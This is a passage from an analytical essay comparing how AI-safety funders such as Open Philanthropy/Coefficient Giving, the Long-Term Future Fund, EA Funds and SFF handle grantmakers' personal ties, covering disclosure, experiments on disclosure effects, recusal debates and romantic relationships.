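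Karnofsky's main reason was how much time public writing took. He had spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts about why AI risk was a good cause for philanthropists, and they only outlined the argument. General readers seldom sent useful criticism, so Open Philanthropy relied mostly on "the communities with the most knowledge of our issues" for it. He also worried about harassment and about helping opponents anticipate what grantees would do. For most grants without a write-up, Open Philanthropy would still publish the date, amount and recipient.

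This argument is reasonable for technical judgements but weaker for conflicts of interest. A funder can disclose a friendship in one sentence, and readers need no expertise to understand it. The people who know most about AI safety are also the most likely to be friends of the investigator or to want a grant themselves, so they are unlikely to complain about favouritism.

In 2017, Open Philanthropy changed its approach to disclosing personal ties and removed most past disclosures from its website. The *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says that Open Philanthropy's thinking about what information was important to share had evolved, and that some disclosures "seemed to unnecessarily infringe on the privacy of our staff and grantees". Open Philanthropy kept a few that people had already discussed publicly or that readers needed to understand the case for a grant, and the OpenAI disclosure stayed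 online. It may still publish a tie when it thinks this would help other donors. It continued to require internal disclosure, and it rejected a ban on grants involving personal connections because that would rule out some of its best opportunities.

The privacy argument is strong. A researcher who applies for a grant while dating a member of the funder's staff has not agreed to have the relationship announced on a website, where people can still find it after a break-up. Publication could also make internal disclosure less honest, because an investigator who expects the public to read about a friendship may decide it isn't close enough to report. Open Philanthropy did not make this argument, but it may be the best one for keeping the lists private.

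The claim about what is important to share is harder to assess because Open Philanthropy did not explain what had changed its mind. Critics have pointed out that under the new policy it could face the same situation as in the OpenAI grant and never tell the public. Coefficient Giving still lists many of its grants in public databases, with exceptions for safety. But if a grant has no disclosure, a reader can't tell whether there was no tie, the approvers knew of one and judged it harmless, or nobody told them about it.

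A funder could publish yearly totals without naming anyone: how many grants involved a disclosed tie, how many went to an independent reviewer, and how often the investigator stepped aside. These totals would show whether ties are still most common in AI and whether the funder acts on them, though not whether any particular grant was fair. The public policy summaries from 2025 and 2026 include no such figures.

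Grantees can also disclose ties. On 17 August 2017, the Centre for Effective Altruism announced a $2.5 million grant from Open Philanthropy. *Announcing grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) disclosed that the grant investigator, Nick Beckstead, was also one of the Centre's trustees. A grantee would probably be more reluctant to disclose a romantic relationship between its director and the investigator than a professional tie such as a board seat.

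### How internal disclosure works

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, the public summary of an internal document, describes the system in 2026. Each grant investigator keeps a list of relationships and financial interests that could affect their grants. The list covers family, romantic partners, close friends, anyone who supports them financially, former employers, mentors, mentees and anything else that might create a conflict. Investigators need to list a tie only if it might overlap with their grants, so someone who works on AI need not report a sister who teaches in a primary school.

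Investigators must update the list at least once a year, and Coefficient encourages them to add new conflicts as they arise. An investigator who updates the list in January and starts dating a researcher in February could wait eleven months before the next required update. Investigators must also make sure, at the start of every investigation or renewal, that their manager and any other approvers know about a conflict and any steps they have to take, which should bring the relationship to light sooner. Both rules could still miss a relationship that begins halfway through a three-month investigation if the investigator doesn't report it.

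Coefficient's legal team reviews the lists, consulting the leadership and sometimes the investigator, and recommends what to do. The mildest remedy is to tell the other approvers. The team can also recommend that an independent reviewer evaluate the grant or that the investigator leave the investigation. The choice depends on how intense the conflict is, how great the real or apparent risk of bias is, and whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available. Considering who else could do the work is practical, but a serious conflict might get a mild remedy because nobody else at Coefficient knows the subject. The approvers would also find it hardest to check the investigator's judgement on such a grant.

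The system depends on what investigators choose to report, since lawyers can't review friendships they don't know about. To encourage candour, Coefficient promises never to hold over-disclosure against anyone, and it warns that failing to disclose a conflict may count as a performance issue. The duty to keep a list applies to people who investigate or recommend grants. An approver who is friends with an applicant seems to come under a more general rule that staff should take other conflicts to the legal team as soon as they can foresee them.

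MAC Philanthropies' *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires people to file a disclosure statement when they join and every year afterwards, and asks them to promptly report personal or romantic relationships with grantees. Mellon Foundation's *Conflicts of Interest and Disclosure Policy* directs questions to the chief legal officer and warns that an apparent conflict can matter as much as a real one. EA Funds and the LTFF also have rules on when a fund manager must step aside.

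### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The 2025 summary, published when Coefficient was still called Open Philanthropy, lists the same ties and range of remedies. Some of the wording has since become softer. In 2025 the legal team prepared a "material conflicts" list that required the investigator to take certain steps, while in 2026 the team "recommends mitigation measures". Investigators "should aim to" keep their lists current in the 2025 text and "are encouraged to" in the 2026 one. This may be ordinary editing, since the 2026 text still refers to required steps. Coefficient also removed the examples of conflicts, including one about investigating a grant to a friend or romantic partner, so outsiders have less to help them judge what it considers a conflict.

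The main addition is a section on nonprofit boards. Coefficient now generally discourages its staff from joining them, especially the boards of grantees and potential grantees, though it allows this under certain conditions. It suggests that staff attend as observers or give the organisation detailed feedback instead. Directors owe an organisation loyalty and often confidentiality, and both can conflict with a grantmaker's job. For example, a director might learn in confidence that a charity's main project is failing while colleagues at Coefficient are deciding whether to renew its grant. The 2025 summary had no such section, and its only mention of a board concerned a company that sold services to Open Philanthropy. The new policy is a considerable change of attitude from 2017, when a board seat was central to the case for the OpenAI grant.

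Neither summary mentions housemates. An investigator would have to report a housemate who was also a close friend or partner, and the request for "any other interests" that might create a conflict could cover the rest. But an investigator in a group house of eight might honestly not think of some residents as ties to report. If one of them applies for a grant that will pay their share of the rent, the investigator has a financial reason to want it approved. Since shared housing is so common in this field, and was one of the ties disclosed in the OpenAI grant, it is odd that Coefficient leaves investigators to decide whether housemates count, when adding "housemates" to the list would settle it.

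### Experiments on disclosure

An approver who hears about a tie is supposed to correct for it. Researchers have tested whether people can do this with advice from someone who has a financial conflict, with discouraging results. The best-known experiment is in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), and Cain's dissertation of the same name gives the details.

In the experiment, 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University played six rounds of a guessing game with jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. Each estimator got a written suggestion from an adviser, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and then guessed its value. Estimators could earn up to $5 for an accurate guess, and some advisers were paid on the same terms. The other advisers earned more the further the estimator guessed above the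 true value, up to $5.50, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. Half of these advisers' suggestions carried a bold notice explaining how the adviser was paid.

| Average per round | Advisers paid for accuracy | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
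| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure more than doubled the amount by which conflicted advisers exaggerated. Estimators who saw the disclosure discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, but the advice itself had risen by $4, and their errors grew significantly. The extra discounting was not statistically significant, and the fall in their earnings narrowly missed significance.

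Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggested two reasons why advisers behaved worse. An adviser who expects the listener to discount a suggestion may inflate it to compensate, which they called strategic exaggeration. An adviser may also feel less guilty about exaggerating once the listener has been warned, which they called moral licensing. They examined both mechanisms further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

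Listeners do badly partly because a number influences them even when they distrust it. Cain describes another experiment, in which 112 students estimated figures such as the US population after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some also read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced their answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

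Cain acknowledged a flaw in the coin experiment: people tended to guess too low, so exaggerated advice sometimes pushed them towards the truth. The jars were worth $18.16 on average, and the average guess with disclosure was almost exactly right even though individual guesses were less accurate. A follow-up with 261 people used the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which participants could judge better. Each adviser kept the same partner for all four rounds and wrote out the disclosure by hand. Disclosure led estimators to discount the advice significantly, which tended to make them more accurate. But conflicted advisers again exaggerated most when they had disclosed, and disclosure affected earnings much as it had in the coin experiment.

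### When disclosure works better

In later experiments, reported in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, Church and Kuang (2009) paired 202 students as investors and advisers. The adviser suggested a value between 1 and 100 for a risky asset, and earned more if the investor put money in and guessed a high value. Investors could refuse to invest, and in some sessions they could also pay 10 points to have an adviser fined 25 points for bad advice. Without disclosure, advice missed the unbiased figure by an average of 20 points, whether or not fines were possible. Disclosure alone reduced the average error to 15 points, which was not a significant change, and disclosure with possible fines reduced it to 10. When investors knew about the conflict but could not fine the adviser, 22% refused to invest, compared with none of those who did not know.

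*Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure could reduce bias where advisers thought the norm was to put clients first, and increase it where they thought the norm was self-interest. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found in three experiments that disclosure can help when advisers are able to avoid the conflict. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy) found that concern for reputation restrained self-serving advice, but only when advisers did not have to disclose.

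Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the experiments favourable to disclosure make dishonesty unrealistically easy to spot. Church and Kuang's advisers knew the range in which the true value lay, so any who went outside it were knowingly giving wrong advice, and they were certain to be fined if an investor asked for it. Real advisers with conflicts mostly believe what they say. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the criticism applies well to friendship. An investigator who overrates a friend's research plan is probably sincere, and so can't be caught lying.

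In six experiments, *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that disclosing a conflict of interest could lower people's trust in advice while making them feel more obliged to follow it. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2019) traced part of this sense of obligation to a fear that rejecting the advice would look like an accusation of bias. The fear was weaker when the disclosure came from an outside source instead of the adviser. At Coefficient, the investigator is responsible for making sure approvers know about a conflict. These results suggest that the legal team should tell them instead, so that sceptical approvers have less reason to worry about insulting a colleague.

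Expert readers may not use a disclosure. *The impact of revealing authors’ conflicts of interests in peer review* (John and colleagues, 2019) reports a field trial covering nearly 1,500 papers submitted to the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* over four years. Telling reviewers about authors' conflicts had no effect on their ratings, although the reviewers thought conflicts were important and believed they could correct for them. UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don’t Affect Peer Review* (2019) suggests that they lacked clear guidance on how a conflict should change their evaluation.

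### How far a grant committee resembles the experiments

None of these experiments involved grants to friends. Grant approval resembles the coin game mainly in that the approver knows less than the investigator and has to judge something uncertain from the investigator's account. If an investigator proposes $400,000 for a friend, an approver who learns of the friendship might cut it to $350,000, when an investigator who didn't know the applicant would have proposed $200,000 or nothing. Approvers also get little feedback on how much to discount such proposals. A research grant can take years to show results, and even then nobody knows what another applicant would have done with the money.

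A grant committee is better protected in other ways. An investigator doesn't earn a bonus when an approver overestimates a friend's project, and has to keep working with the same approvers, who can ask for evidence or say no. Most grantmakers presumably also want the money to do good, which is closer to the "clients first" norm in Sah's experiments than to a game about coins, so they have little reason to exaggerate deliberately. Moral licensing seems the more plausible danger, because an investigator who has declared a friendship may feel free to argue for the friend as hard as they like.

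The evidence is therefore a poor guide to how much a friendship biases a grant decision, but it gives good reason to doubt that telling the approvers about the friendship is enough. Peer reviewers were experts with no stake in the papers, yet they made no use of the disclosures. Disclosure is more useful when it leads the legal team to bring in an independent reviewer, because the approvers then have a second opinion and do not have to guess how much to discount the first.

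## When a grantmaker must step aside

Recusal means stepping out of a decision because of a conflict of interest. Under some policies, a recused grantmaker only loses their vote, while under others they must also leave the discussion and say nothing about the applicant. The choice matters most at a small fund, where the grantmaker with the conflict often understands the applicant's work best. Members and donors of one such fund, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), argued about recusal in public.

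### The LTFF's practice in 2019

In 2019 the LTFF had no formal list of what counted as a conflict. Its members kept applications in a shared spreadsheet, where each entered a vote and a suggested amount. A member with a possible conflict, or a colleague who suspected one, described it in a comment in the applicant's row. The other members then decided whether the member with the possible conflict should withdraw from voting. They had so far always agreed with that member's own opinion, so in practice members judged their own conflicts. But any member could veto any grant, so a colleague who suspected favouritism could block it.

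A member who lived with an applicant did not automatically lose their vote, but the others were usually reluctant to rely on that member's opinion alone, so they looked for outside views. Members expected anyone who was or had been an applicant's partner to withdraw, though this had apparently never come up. They disclosed long friendships and past work with applicants in the published write-up. They also flagged quarrels with applicants, but usually left these out of the write-up.

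If a conflicted member's vote had affected the result, the write-up described the conflict, and sometimes a colleague with a weaker tie added a second assessment. In one case, a member met and started dating a potential grantee after voting had finished. The fund reported no undue influence, and no voting rule could have covered the case.

### The 2020 draft policy

In February 2020, *Request for Feedback* (Habryka, 2020) presented a draft policy for the LTFF and asked EA Forum readers to comment. It supplemented a general policy on financial and professional ties that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which ran EA Funds, was still drafting. Because the LTFF expected to make many of its grants to people its members already knew, few ties would require recusal under the draft, and the fund would compensate by publishing more of them.

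| Member's tie to the applicant | What the draft required |
|---|---|
| Current romantic or sexual partner, or one from the past year | Recusal |
| Close family | Recusal |
| Substantial relationship that ended more than a year ago | Public disclosure if the member votes and the grant goes ahead |
| Metamour (a partner's other partner) | The same |
| Housemate | The same |
| A partner or very close friend works for the applicant or gets money from them | The same |
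| Close friend, or partner in a significant project | Disclosure, but no recusal |
| Other friend | Nothing |

The draft gave numerical definitions for terms that most policies leave vague. A past relationship was "substantial" if it had involved more than three dates or lasted longer than two weeks. A close friend was someone with whom the member had spent about four hours a month over the past year, alone or in a small group. A joint project was significant if it had at least $10,000 at stake or had taken more than 50 hours. The threshold for close friendship works out to about 48 hours a year, nearly the same as the 50-hour threshold for joint projects.

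Any such threshold treats similar cases on either side of it differently. A member who had broken up with an applicant 11 months earlier had to step aside. After 13 months the member could vote, but the fund would disclose the past relationship if it made the grant. Since the fund did not generally publish recusals, a member who wanted to keep the relationship private could choose not to vote. One commenter, MichaelStJules, suggested letting applicants protect their privacy in the same way, by asking for a particular member's recusal. Habryka replied that applicants would see the write-up before publication and could then ask for changes or for a new vote without that member.

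Rejected applicants had less protection. The fund did not reveal who they were, so it planned no conflict statements for rejections. If a member voted against someone they had dated two years earlier, nobody outside the fund would learn about it. Habryka regretted that this left many decisions without accountability.

The draft also listed softer warning signs, such as an applicant in serious financial trouble, a history of arguments online, a large favour owed, or an intense shared experience like a week-long silent retreat. The last item was whether a member would find it unusually hard emotionally to turn the applicant down. This is probably the best test, because the dates and hours only roughly estimate that difficulty, but only the member can apply the test.

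Habryka's draft for the LTFF was laxer on one point than the CEA policy it supplemented. CEA's draft treated an organisation that employed a member's partner as the member's "own organization", so the member had to stay out of the decision. Habryka's draft said that a partner's job with the applicant did not require recusal. CEA's stricter rule would presumably have applied, but a member who read only Habryka's draft would have thought they could take part.

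### The case against recusal

Habryka thought recusal was a bad tool for a fund like the LTFF. Usually only one or two members knew enough about a project and the people behind it to judge the application, and they were also the most likely to have ties to the applicant. All the members were part-time and could not realistically spend more than an hour of the whole committee's time on one grant. If the expert stepped aside, the others could either turn down a promising project or take the expert's word for it, in which case their votes would mostly reflect their trust in a colleague. Habryka thought this would be less accountable than letting the expert vote openly.

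He also worried that if knowing a grantmaker makes a grant less likely, people running good projects have a reason to avoid grantmakers, and grantmakers have a reason not to get to know the projects that excite them most. His example was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. As he understood it, many Open Philanthropy staff had worked on projects that grew into it, and some of those staff later went to work there. He doubted that the staff involved had recused themselves from its grants, because they knew the most about it.

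Habryka preferred to let the conflicted member vote while the fund examined the application more closely. Members would gather more references, give the conflicted vote less weight, and veto the grant internally if it seemed to result from the conflict of interest. The fund would then publish the conflict, and donors could say if they thought the grant was bad. He wanted to start with lax rules and tighten them later, because donors can see and criticise a grant to a friend but can't see the good grants that a strict rule prevented.

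Karnofsky had made a more general version of this argument in 2016, in a post on hits-based giving for Open Philanthropy. He compared a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths with another that had a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so a funder that cares only about the average should value them equally. Karnofsky suspected that a few enormous successes account for most of what philanthropy achieves. A funder should therefore avoid any rule that systematically excludes the biggest successes, even if the rule is sensible elsewhere.

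He applied this to his own household. His interest in effective altruism had led him to befriend and live with people who shared it, including some whose opinions he valued most. If he asked his friends not to advise him or seek Open Philanthropy's support, he would lose their ideas, perhaps including one of the few that mattered. He accepted that close relationships greatly increase the risk of bias. To guard against it, staff would tell decision-makers about relevant connections, look for the best counterarguments, learn the important issues themselves, ask how their relationships might be distorting their views, and consult colleagues without such ties.

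This is a good argument for letting friends apply or give advice, but a much weaker one for letting a grantmaker decide on a friend's grant, since a colleague can decide after hearing everything the grantmaker knows. Karnofsky's last safeguard already depends on colleagues without ties having something useful to add.

The rarity of big successes can also be an argument against favouritism, not only against recusal rules. Suppose a fund makes ten grants of equal size, and one of them achieves more than the other nine together. If a recusal rule makes the fund miss that one, it loses most of its impact. A weak grant to a grantmaker's friend seems a smaller loss, at a tenth of the budget. But if that grant displaces a stranger who would have been the success, favouritism does as much damage as the recusal rule. The argument therefore depends on whether the best applicants are mostly people the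 grantmakers already know, and Karnofsky gave no figures on that.

Ben Pace, another commenter on the LTFF draft, pointed out that chief executives promote and fire people they have lived with or befriended, and often do it well. He thought disciplined people could judge their friends fairly. Some surely can, but a grantmaker who overrates a friend's research doesn't get the clear feedback that a chief executive usually gets from the company's performance after keeping an incompetent friend on staff.

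### The case for recusal

Will Bradshaw found the draft too lax. He thought it obvious that close friendship or active collaboration should require recusal and ordinary friendship should require disclosure. An anonymous commenter could not imagine voting objectively on a housemate, especially one desperate for money, and doubted that people in general could.

Several commenters thought Habryka had exaggerated the drawbacks of recusal. Jonas Vollmer, who later ran EA Funds, wrote that they seemed minimal, because a recused member could still supply information while the others voted. The others would also have to examine the application more carefully, which Habryka said he wanted. Vollmer considered an internal veto less reliable because it depended on colleagues paying attention, and public disclosure more invasive because it exposed the private lives of members and applicants. Ozzie Gooen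 compared the situation to hiring, where one person can recommend a candidate and others do the interviews. He added that recusal would make friendships less awkward, since friends would worry less about being judged.

Habryka replied that the information doesn't get through in practice. In his experience, recused people stop arguing for a grant, even when they have the best reasons for it. People who could talk to each other for hundreds of hours might pass on what the expert knew, but he did not expect a loosely connected committee to do so. He had never seen a group do it successfully.

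Part of this disagreement was over the meaning of "recusal". The draft defined it as not casting a vote, which would leave a member free to write ten pages in favour of a friend. Larks, a pseudonymous commenter, was thinking of the US Supreme Court, where a recused judge also stays out of the debate. Larks wrote that the policy would have achieved nothing if conflicted members still effectively made the decision, so other members should research the application themselves. CEA's general policy was a compromise that barred members from proposing or advocating grants to their own organisations but let them give relevant information in a neutral way, usually when colleagues asked for it. The draft could have applied the same rule to housemates.

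Neither side had data. Habryka's account of experts staying silent is plausible for busy volunteers, but their silence may be a habit that a fund could change by asking for a written assessment. Vollmer's solution is also plausible if someone else on the committee understands the assessment well enough to question it.

Habryka worried that if friendship required recusal, very often only one member would be able to vote. An anonymous commenter wanted a guarantee that at least two people would make every decision, and that nobody would lose a grant for having ties to several members. The commenter also suggested appointing members with few links to the Bay Area, but Habryka answered that he was already the only member living there. The shortage of voters would therefore have come from friendships across a small international field as well as from shared housing in Berkeley.

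Commenters also objected to taking Open Philanthropy as a model. It mainly advised a few donors who could ask its staff about anything, whereas the LTFF raised money from people who had only its public reports. Larks compared this to the difference between a private company and a publicly traded one, which has to tell its shareholders much more. Habryka said he wanted to copy only Open Philanthropy's reluctance to use recusal, and agreed that the LTFF should keep disclosing more than Open Philanthropy did.

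Another option was to have someone outside the committee handle difficult cases. Habryka had suggested a small external board but came to doubt the idea, because he thought organisations with many boards tend to spread responsibility until nobody feels it, and this board would have even less time than the fund. HowieL, a commenter, thought a board could prevent very bad mistakes with little effort. Hamish Hobbs described a lighter arrangement from the Australian public service, in which officials tell a senior manager about any tie that might look suspicious. The manager decides what to do and keeps a private record in case someone raises concerns later. This can take a single exchange of emails, and the person with the tie doesn't decide how much it matters.

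### How openly to name intimate ties

The liveliest argument among commenters was about the draft's wording. rmoehn imagined a conservative donor checking the fine print and finding "metamour", "consumption of drugs" and repeated references to sex. HowieL added that if other funds cover the same relationships with a phrase like "important social relationships", the LTFF would look like the fund whose staff take psychedelics with grantees, and donors would be no better informed. bmg compared the draft to a CV that includes the applicant's sexual history, which may be honest but gives an employer reason to doubt the applicant's judgement.

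Habryka thought professional language often helps people avoid accountability. He said that more than half of the conflicts of interest he had seen lead to abuses of power, in effective altruism and elsewhere, came from romantic relationships, and that the institutions' vague policies had done essentially nothing about them. Most of these cases were confidential, so readers could not check the claim. He also said he would rather have a small group of enthusiastic donors than a policy that offended nobody. Larks agreed that if the facts put some donors off, that was "a feature, not a bug". Stefan Schubert replied that it could be either, depending on what the statement said.

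An anonymous commenter thought past relationships should never be made public, whatever wording the fund used, because applicants might stay away or feel pushed into revealing something they would later regret. HowieL agreed, especially when the threshold was two weeks. He also noted that if a precise rule requires a fund to publish every friendship above a certain level, leaving one out shows the friend, and everyone else, that the member doesn't consider the friendship close.

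The best suggestion was to have a short public policy and a longer document with the details, which Habryka thought reasonable. The short policy is enough for donors, who mainly need to know who steps aside and who checks. Fund members need the longer one because someone who went on four dates with an applicant has to know whether that counts, and could easily interpret "important social relationships" in whichever way is more comfortable.

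A precisely worded rule about housemates can still misjudge how close two people are. Habryka had lived in group houses with 18 or more people and had spent less time with many of his housemates than with casual acquaintances. He suggested a cut-off at around seven residents, above which sharing a house would not by itself require a grantmaker to step aside. This would be easy to apply, but it would miss two best friends in a house of 12 unless the rule on close friends covered them.

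### EA Funds makes recusal the default

EA Funds later adopted an internal policy close to what the critics had asked for. Vollmer posted a beta version on the EA Forum, explaining that EA Funds was short of staff and would need a while to publish a polished one. Under the policy, managers should avoid both actual and perceived conflicts while making sure that all relevant information still reaches the people deciding. Potential conflicts include romance, close friendship, close working relationships and living together.

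A manager reports a conflict to the fund's chair, or, if the manager is the chair, to the executive director of EA Funds. They don't have to say whether the tie is a romance or a friendship, though they may indicate how serious it is. By default, the manager stays out of the discussion and the vote, and gives up access to the evaluation document without looking at it, so that colleagues can write freely. If the applicant is a partner or best friend, colleagues also record their votes in that document instead of the usual database, presumably so that the manager can't see them.

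The manager can still help as an outside referee would. In the policy's first example, a manager who is a close friend of a grantee reads the version of the application that EA Funds sends to referees and gives comments to the main investigator, who adds them to the evaluation. This addresses Habryka's worry about experts staying silent, because a named colleague is responsible for collecting what the expert knows.

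In its policy, EA Funds also concedes part of his argument. If recusal would leave the fund unable to evaluate an application, EA Funds first tries to pass it to another good grantmaker. If that is difficult, it prefers an evaluation by someone with a conflict of interest to no evaluation or a much worse one. The chair and the executive director must first discuss the case carefully and consider further precautions. For serious violations of the policy, EA Funds can remove a manager and return the grant money.

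EA Funds asks for much more recusal than the 2020 draft. It also requires much less public disclosure, since managers need not mention conflicts or recusals in public reports. That protects applicants' privacy, but donors cannot tell how often EA Funds uses the exception. The exception could easily become routine in a specialised field, because the fund itself decides whether other grantmakers have good enough judgement to take over.

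EA Funds does not appear to have published a final version, and it has changed a good deal since. It rejoined CEA in mid-2025, and according to *A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement* it has been moving towards full-time leadership for each fund. The LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, launched on 11 August 2026, and EA Funds promised it a new full-time team. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page describes typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000 for early-stage work, so the fund will still deal with many individuals and very small groups.

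The objection that nobody has time to learn what a recused colleague knows is weaker when the team is full-time. But *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the LTFF deliberately relied on people who spent most of their time on research or running organisations, because full-time grantmakers rarely develop deep views of their own. Professional grantmakers may live with fewer applicants, but they may also depend more on outside advisers, who also have ties to applicants.

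The moderators of the EA Forum (2025), which CEA also runs, adopted a rule in July 2025 that accepts such ties as normal. A moderator reports a conflict internally, and the larger it is, the stronger the reason for another moderator to take the lead. The first moderator can still give input. If the case involves their own romantic partner or employer, they should take great care to avoid even appearing to push for a particular outcome.

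### How SFF handles conflicts

Recusal is less disruptive at SFF because no single vote decides a grant. In a 2021 round that distributed $9.6 million, recommenders read the list of applicants and declared their conflicts before the first meeting. At that meeting they voted on each declared conflict, and they also voted on any new ones that came up. A recommender with a conflict could not direct money to the applicant and stayed out of the discussion except to answer questions about it.

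An applicant could still do well if the recommender they lived with stepped aside, because any of the others could fund the whole project. The software took turns on behalf of the recommenders, each time giving $1,000 to whichever applicant that recommender thought would benefit most. At a committee that needs broad agreement, losing the strongest supporter hurts an applicant's chances much more.

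In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, two recommenders likely stepped aside because of a professional tie. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, were two of the six recommenders on the main panel. According to the fund, that panel recommended $46,000 for MIRI, while a separate panel of three recommended $1,561,000. The gap would fit Bourgon and Soares staying out and others stepping in, although the other four members of the main panel may simply have been unenthusiastic. Recommenders could also publicly "disendorse" a grant they disliked, which warns readers about the grant but does not stop it. At least one recommender did so for each of two grants that year.

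Friends often have friends in common, which weakens this arrangement. If a recommender can't fund a housemate, a colleague from the same social circle can. A recommender in the 2021 round advised applicants that it helps to associate with insiders as long as this doesn't create a clear conflict of interest. By this advice, an applicant does best by being well known to several recommenders but not close enough to any of them to trigger a recusal.

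The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) does not say in its public information for the 2026 round how it handles conflicts, and some people can influence decisions before the recommenders meet. Applicants generally need an initial "speculation grant" from one of a group of trusted people, some of them anonymous, whom Tallinn or an SFF adviser has chosen. Recommenders may also invite organisations to apply and, rarely, add an application that did not get a speculation grant. Both are useful ways to find overlooked projects, but an applicant's friend could also use them to help the applicant before anyone has voted on conflicts.

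The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also added outside advisers in 2026. Its *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) describes nine organisations, five of them unnamed, that gave opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which helps carry out SFF's grants, picked them from groups it had worked with or recommended for funding. Three of the four named organisations received recommendations in the 2025 round: the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. The opinions are not binding, and organisations can abstain, but the published description has no rule on when they should. Recommenders usually see how many opinions were positive or negative, but not who gave them. This encourages candour, but it also prevents recommenders from discounting praise from an applicant's friends or criticism from a rival.

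### A comparison from outside AI safety

The Science for Progress Initiative is a research funder within J-PAL, a network of economists known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes. Its reviewers also often know the applicants. Under the initiative's *SfPI Conflict of Interest Policy*, anyone who submits a proposal automatically has a conflict, as does the spouse, partner, parent, child or sibling of anyone named on a proposal. Participants must report any other possible conflict to the co-chairs, who decide whether it is serious enough to matter.

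The recusal covers the whole funding round, including proposals from strangers, because all the proposals compete for the same money. A reviewer who can't vote for her husband's project could still help it by marking down its rivals. The LTFF draft and EA Funds' policy don't prevent this, because they only require a member to stay out of the application where the conflict arises.

The policy lets the board draw on a recused expert's knowledge, which Habryka's critics might have liked. The co-chairs can ask the expert for a written review, but must label it clearly as coming from someone with a conflict. This review does not count towards the minimum number of reviews, so it can't replace an independent one. If fewer than two board members are free of conflicts, the two with the weakest conflicts vote. A similar rule would have addressed Habryka's worry about running out of voters. The co-chairs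 also keep written records of every disclosure and decision.

### One applicant under each policy

Suppose a researcher asks a fund for $80,000 to spend a year studying how to detect deception in AI models. She shares a four-person house with the fund's only specialist in the subject. The two are not dating, and the specialist thinks her plan is excellent.

| Policy | Does the specialist help decide? | What else can the specialist contribute? | Must the funder publish the tie? |
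|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF practice, 2019 | Yes, unless colleagues object | A full assessment, which colleagues check against outside opinions | Yes, if the specialist's vote mattered |
| Habryka's draft, 2020 | Yes, unless the specialist chooses to recuse | A full assessment | Yes, if the specialist votes and the grant goes ahead |
| EA Funds' beta policy | No, unless there is no good alternative | Information and an opinion, like a referee | No |
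| SFF's 2021 procedure | No, if the other recommenders vote that it is a conflict | Answers to questions | No known rule |
| Coefficient Giving's 2026 policy | Depends on what its lawyers recommend | Depends on what its lawyers recommend | No |
| Science for Progress Initiative | No, if the co-chairs find a serious conflict | A labelled written review, if the co-chairs ask for one | No |

EA Funds' policy uses almost exactly this case as its second example. The specialist reports a conflict and leaves the discussion, but the remaining managers can't judge the proposal. They try other grantmakers in the area, who are too busy or, in EA Funds' opinion, not good enough. The chair and executive director then discuss it, perhaps with the trustees, and may make the grant anyway. The researcher could therefore get the same $80,000 on the same specialist's judgement as under the 2020 draft. The difference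 is that two senior people would first have considered the conflict and looked for an alternative, whereas under the draft the public would have learned about the house.

At SFF she would first need a fiscal sponsor, an organisation that receives and manages the money for her, because SFF does not fund independent researchers without one. She would then need another recommender to like the project. If no other recommender knows the subject, she may get nothing, however good her plan is. She would have a better chance under the Science for Progress Initiative's rules, because the voters would have the specialist's labelled review as well as independent ones.

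Small changes to the facts would lead to quite different results. If she and the specialist were a couple, the 2020 draft would require recusal and the Science for Progress Initiative would treat the conflict as automatic. If they lived in an 18-person house and barely spoke, the specialist would not have to report the shared house under Habryka's suggested cut-off. EA Funds' broader test is whether a relationship could significantly bias someone's judgement or appear to. It would probably give a sensible answer in both cases, but it relies on the specialist to apply it honestly.

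The independent reviews cost the most. If two outside researchers each spent four hours on the proposal at $150 an hour, they would cost $1,200, or 1.5% of the grant. The fund could then hear everything the specialist knows without having to rely on it. Finding two reviewers who understand the work and aren't her friends may be harder than paying them, but if the fund can't find any, that shows how much it depends on one person's opinion of a housemate.

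## Dating, polyamory and power over funding

A romantic relationship between a grantmaker and a grantee can bias funding decisions. The person who needs the money may also feel pressure to start the relationship, stay in it or keep quiet about it. A second reviewer can correct for a grantmaker who overrates a partner's research plan, but does little to help an applicant who agreed to a first date because refusing felt risky.

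A grantmaker can put pressure on an applicant without meaning to. Suppose a grantmaker asks out a researcher who has applied for $80,000, and the researcher thinks there is a one in ten chance that refusing would lead to a rejection. Refusing then has an expected cost of $8,000, even if the grantmaker would never let it affect the decision. If the researcher says yes, the grantmaker doesn't see whether the grant influenced the answer. If they become a couple, the researcher faces the same calculation when deciding whether to break up before a renewal or report bad behaviour.

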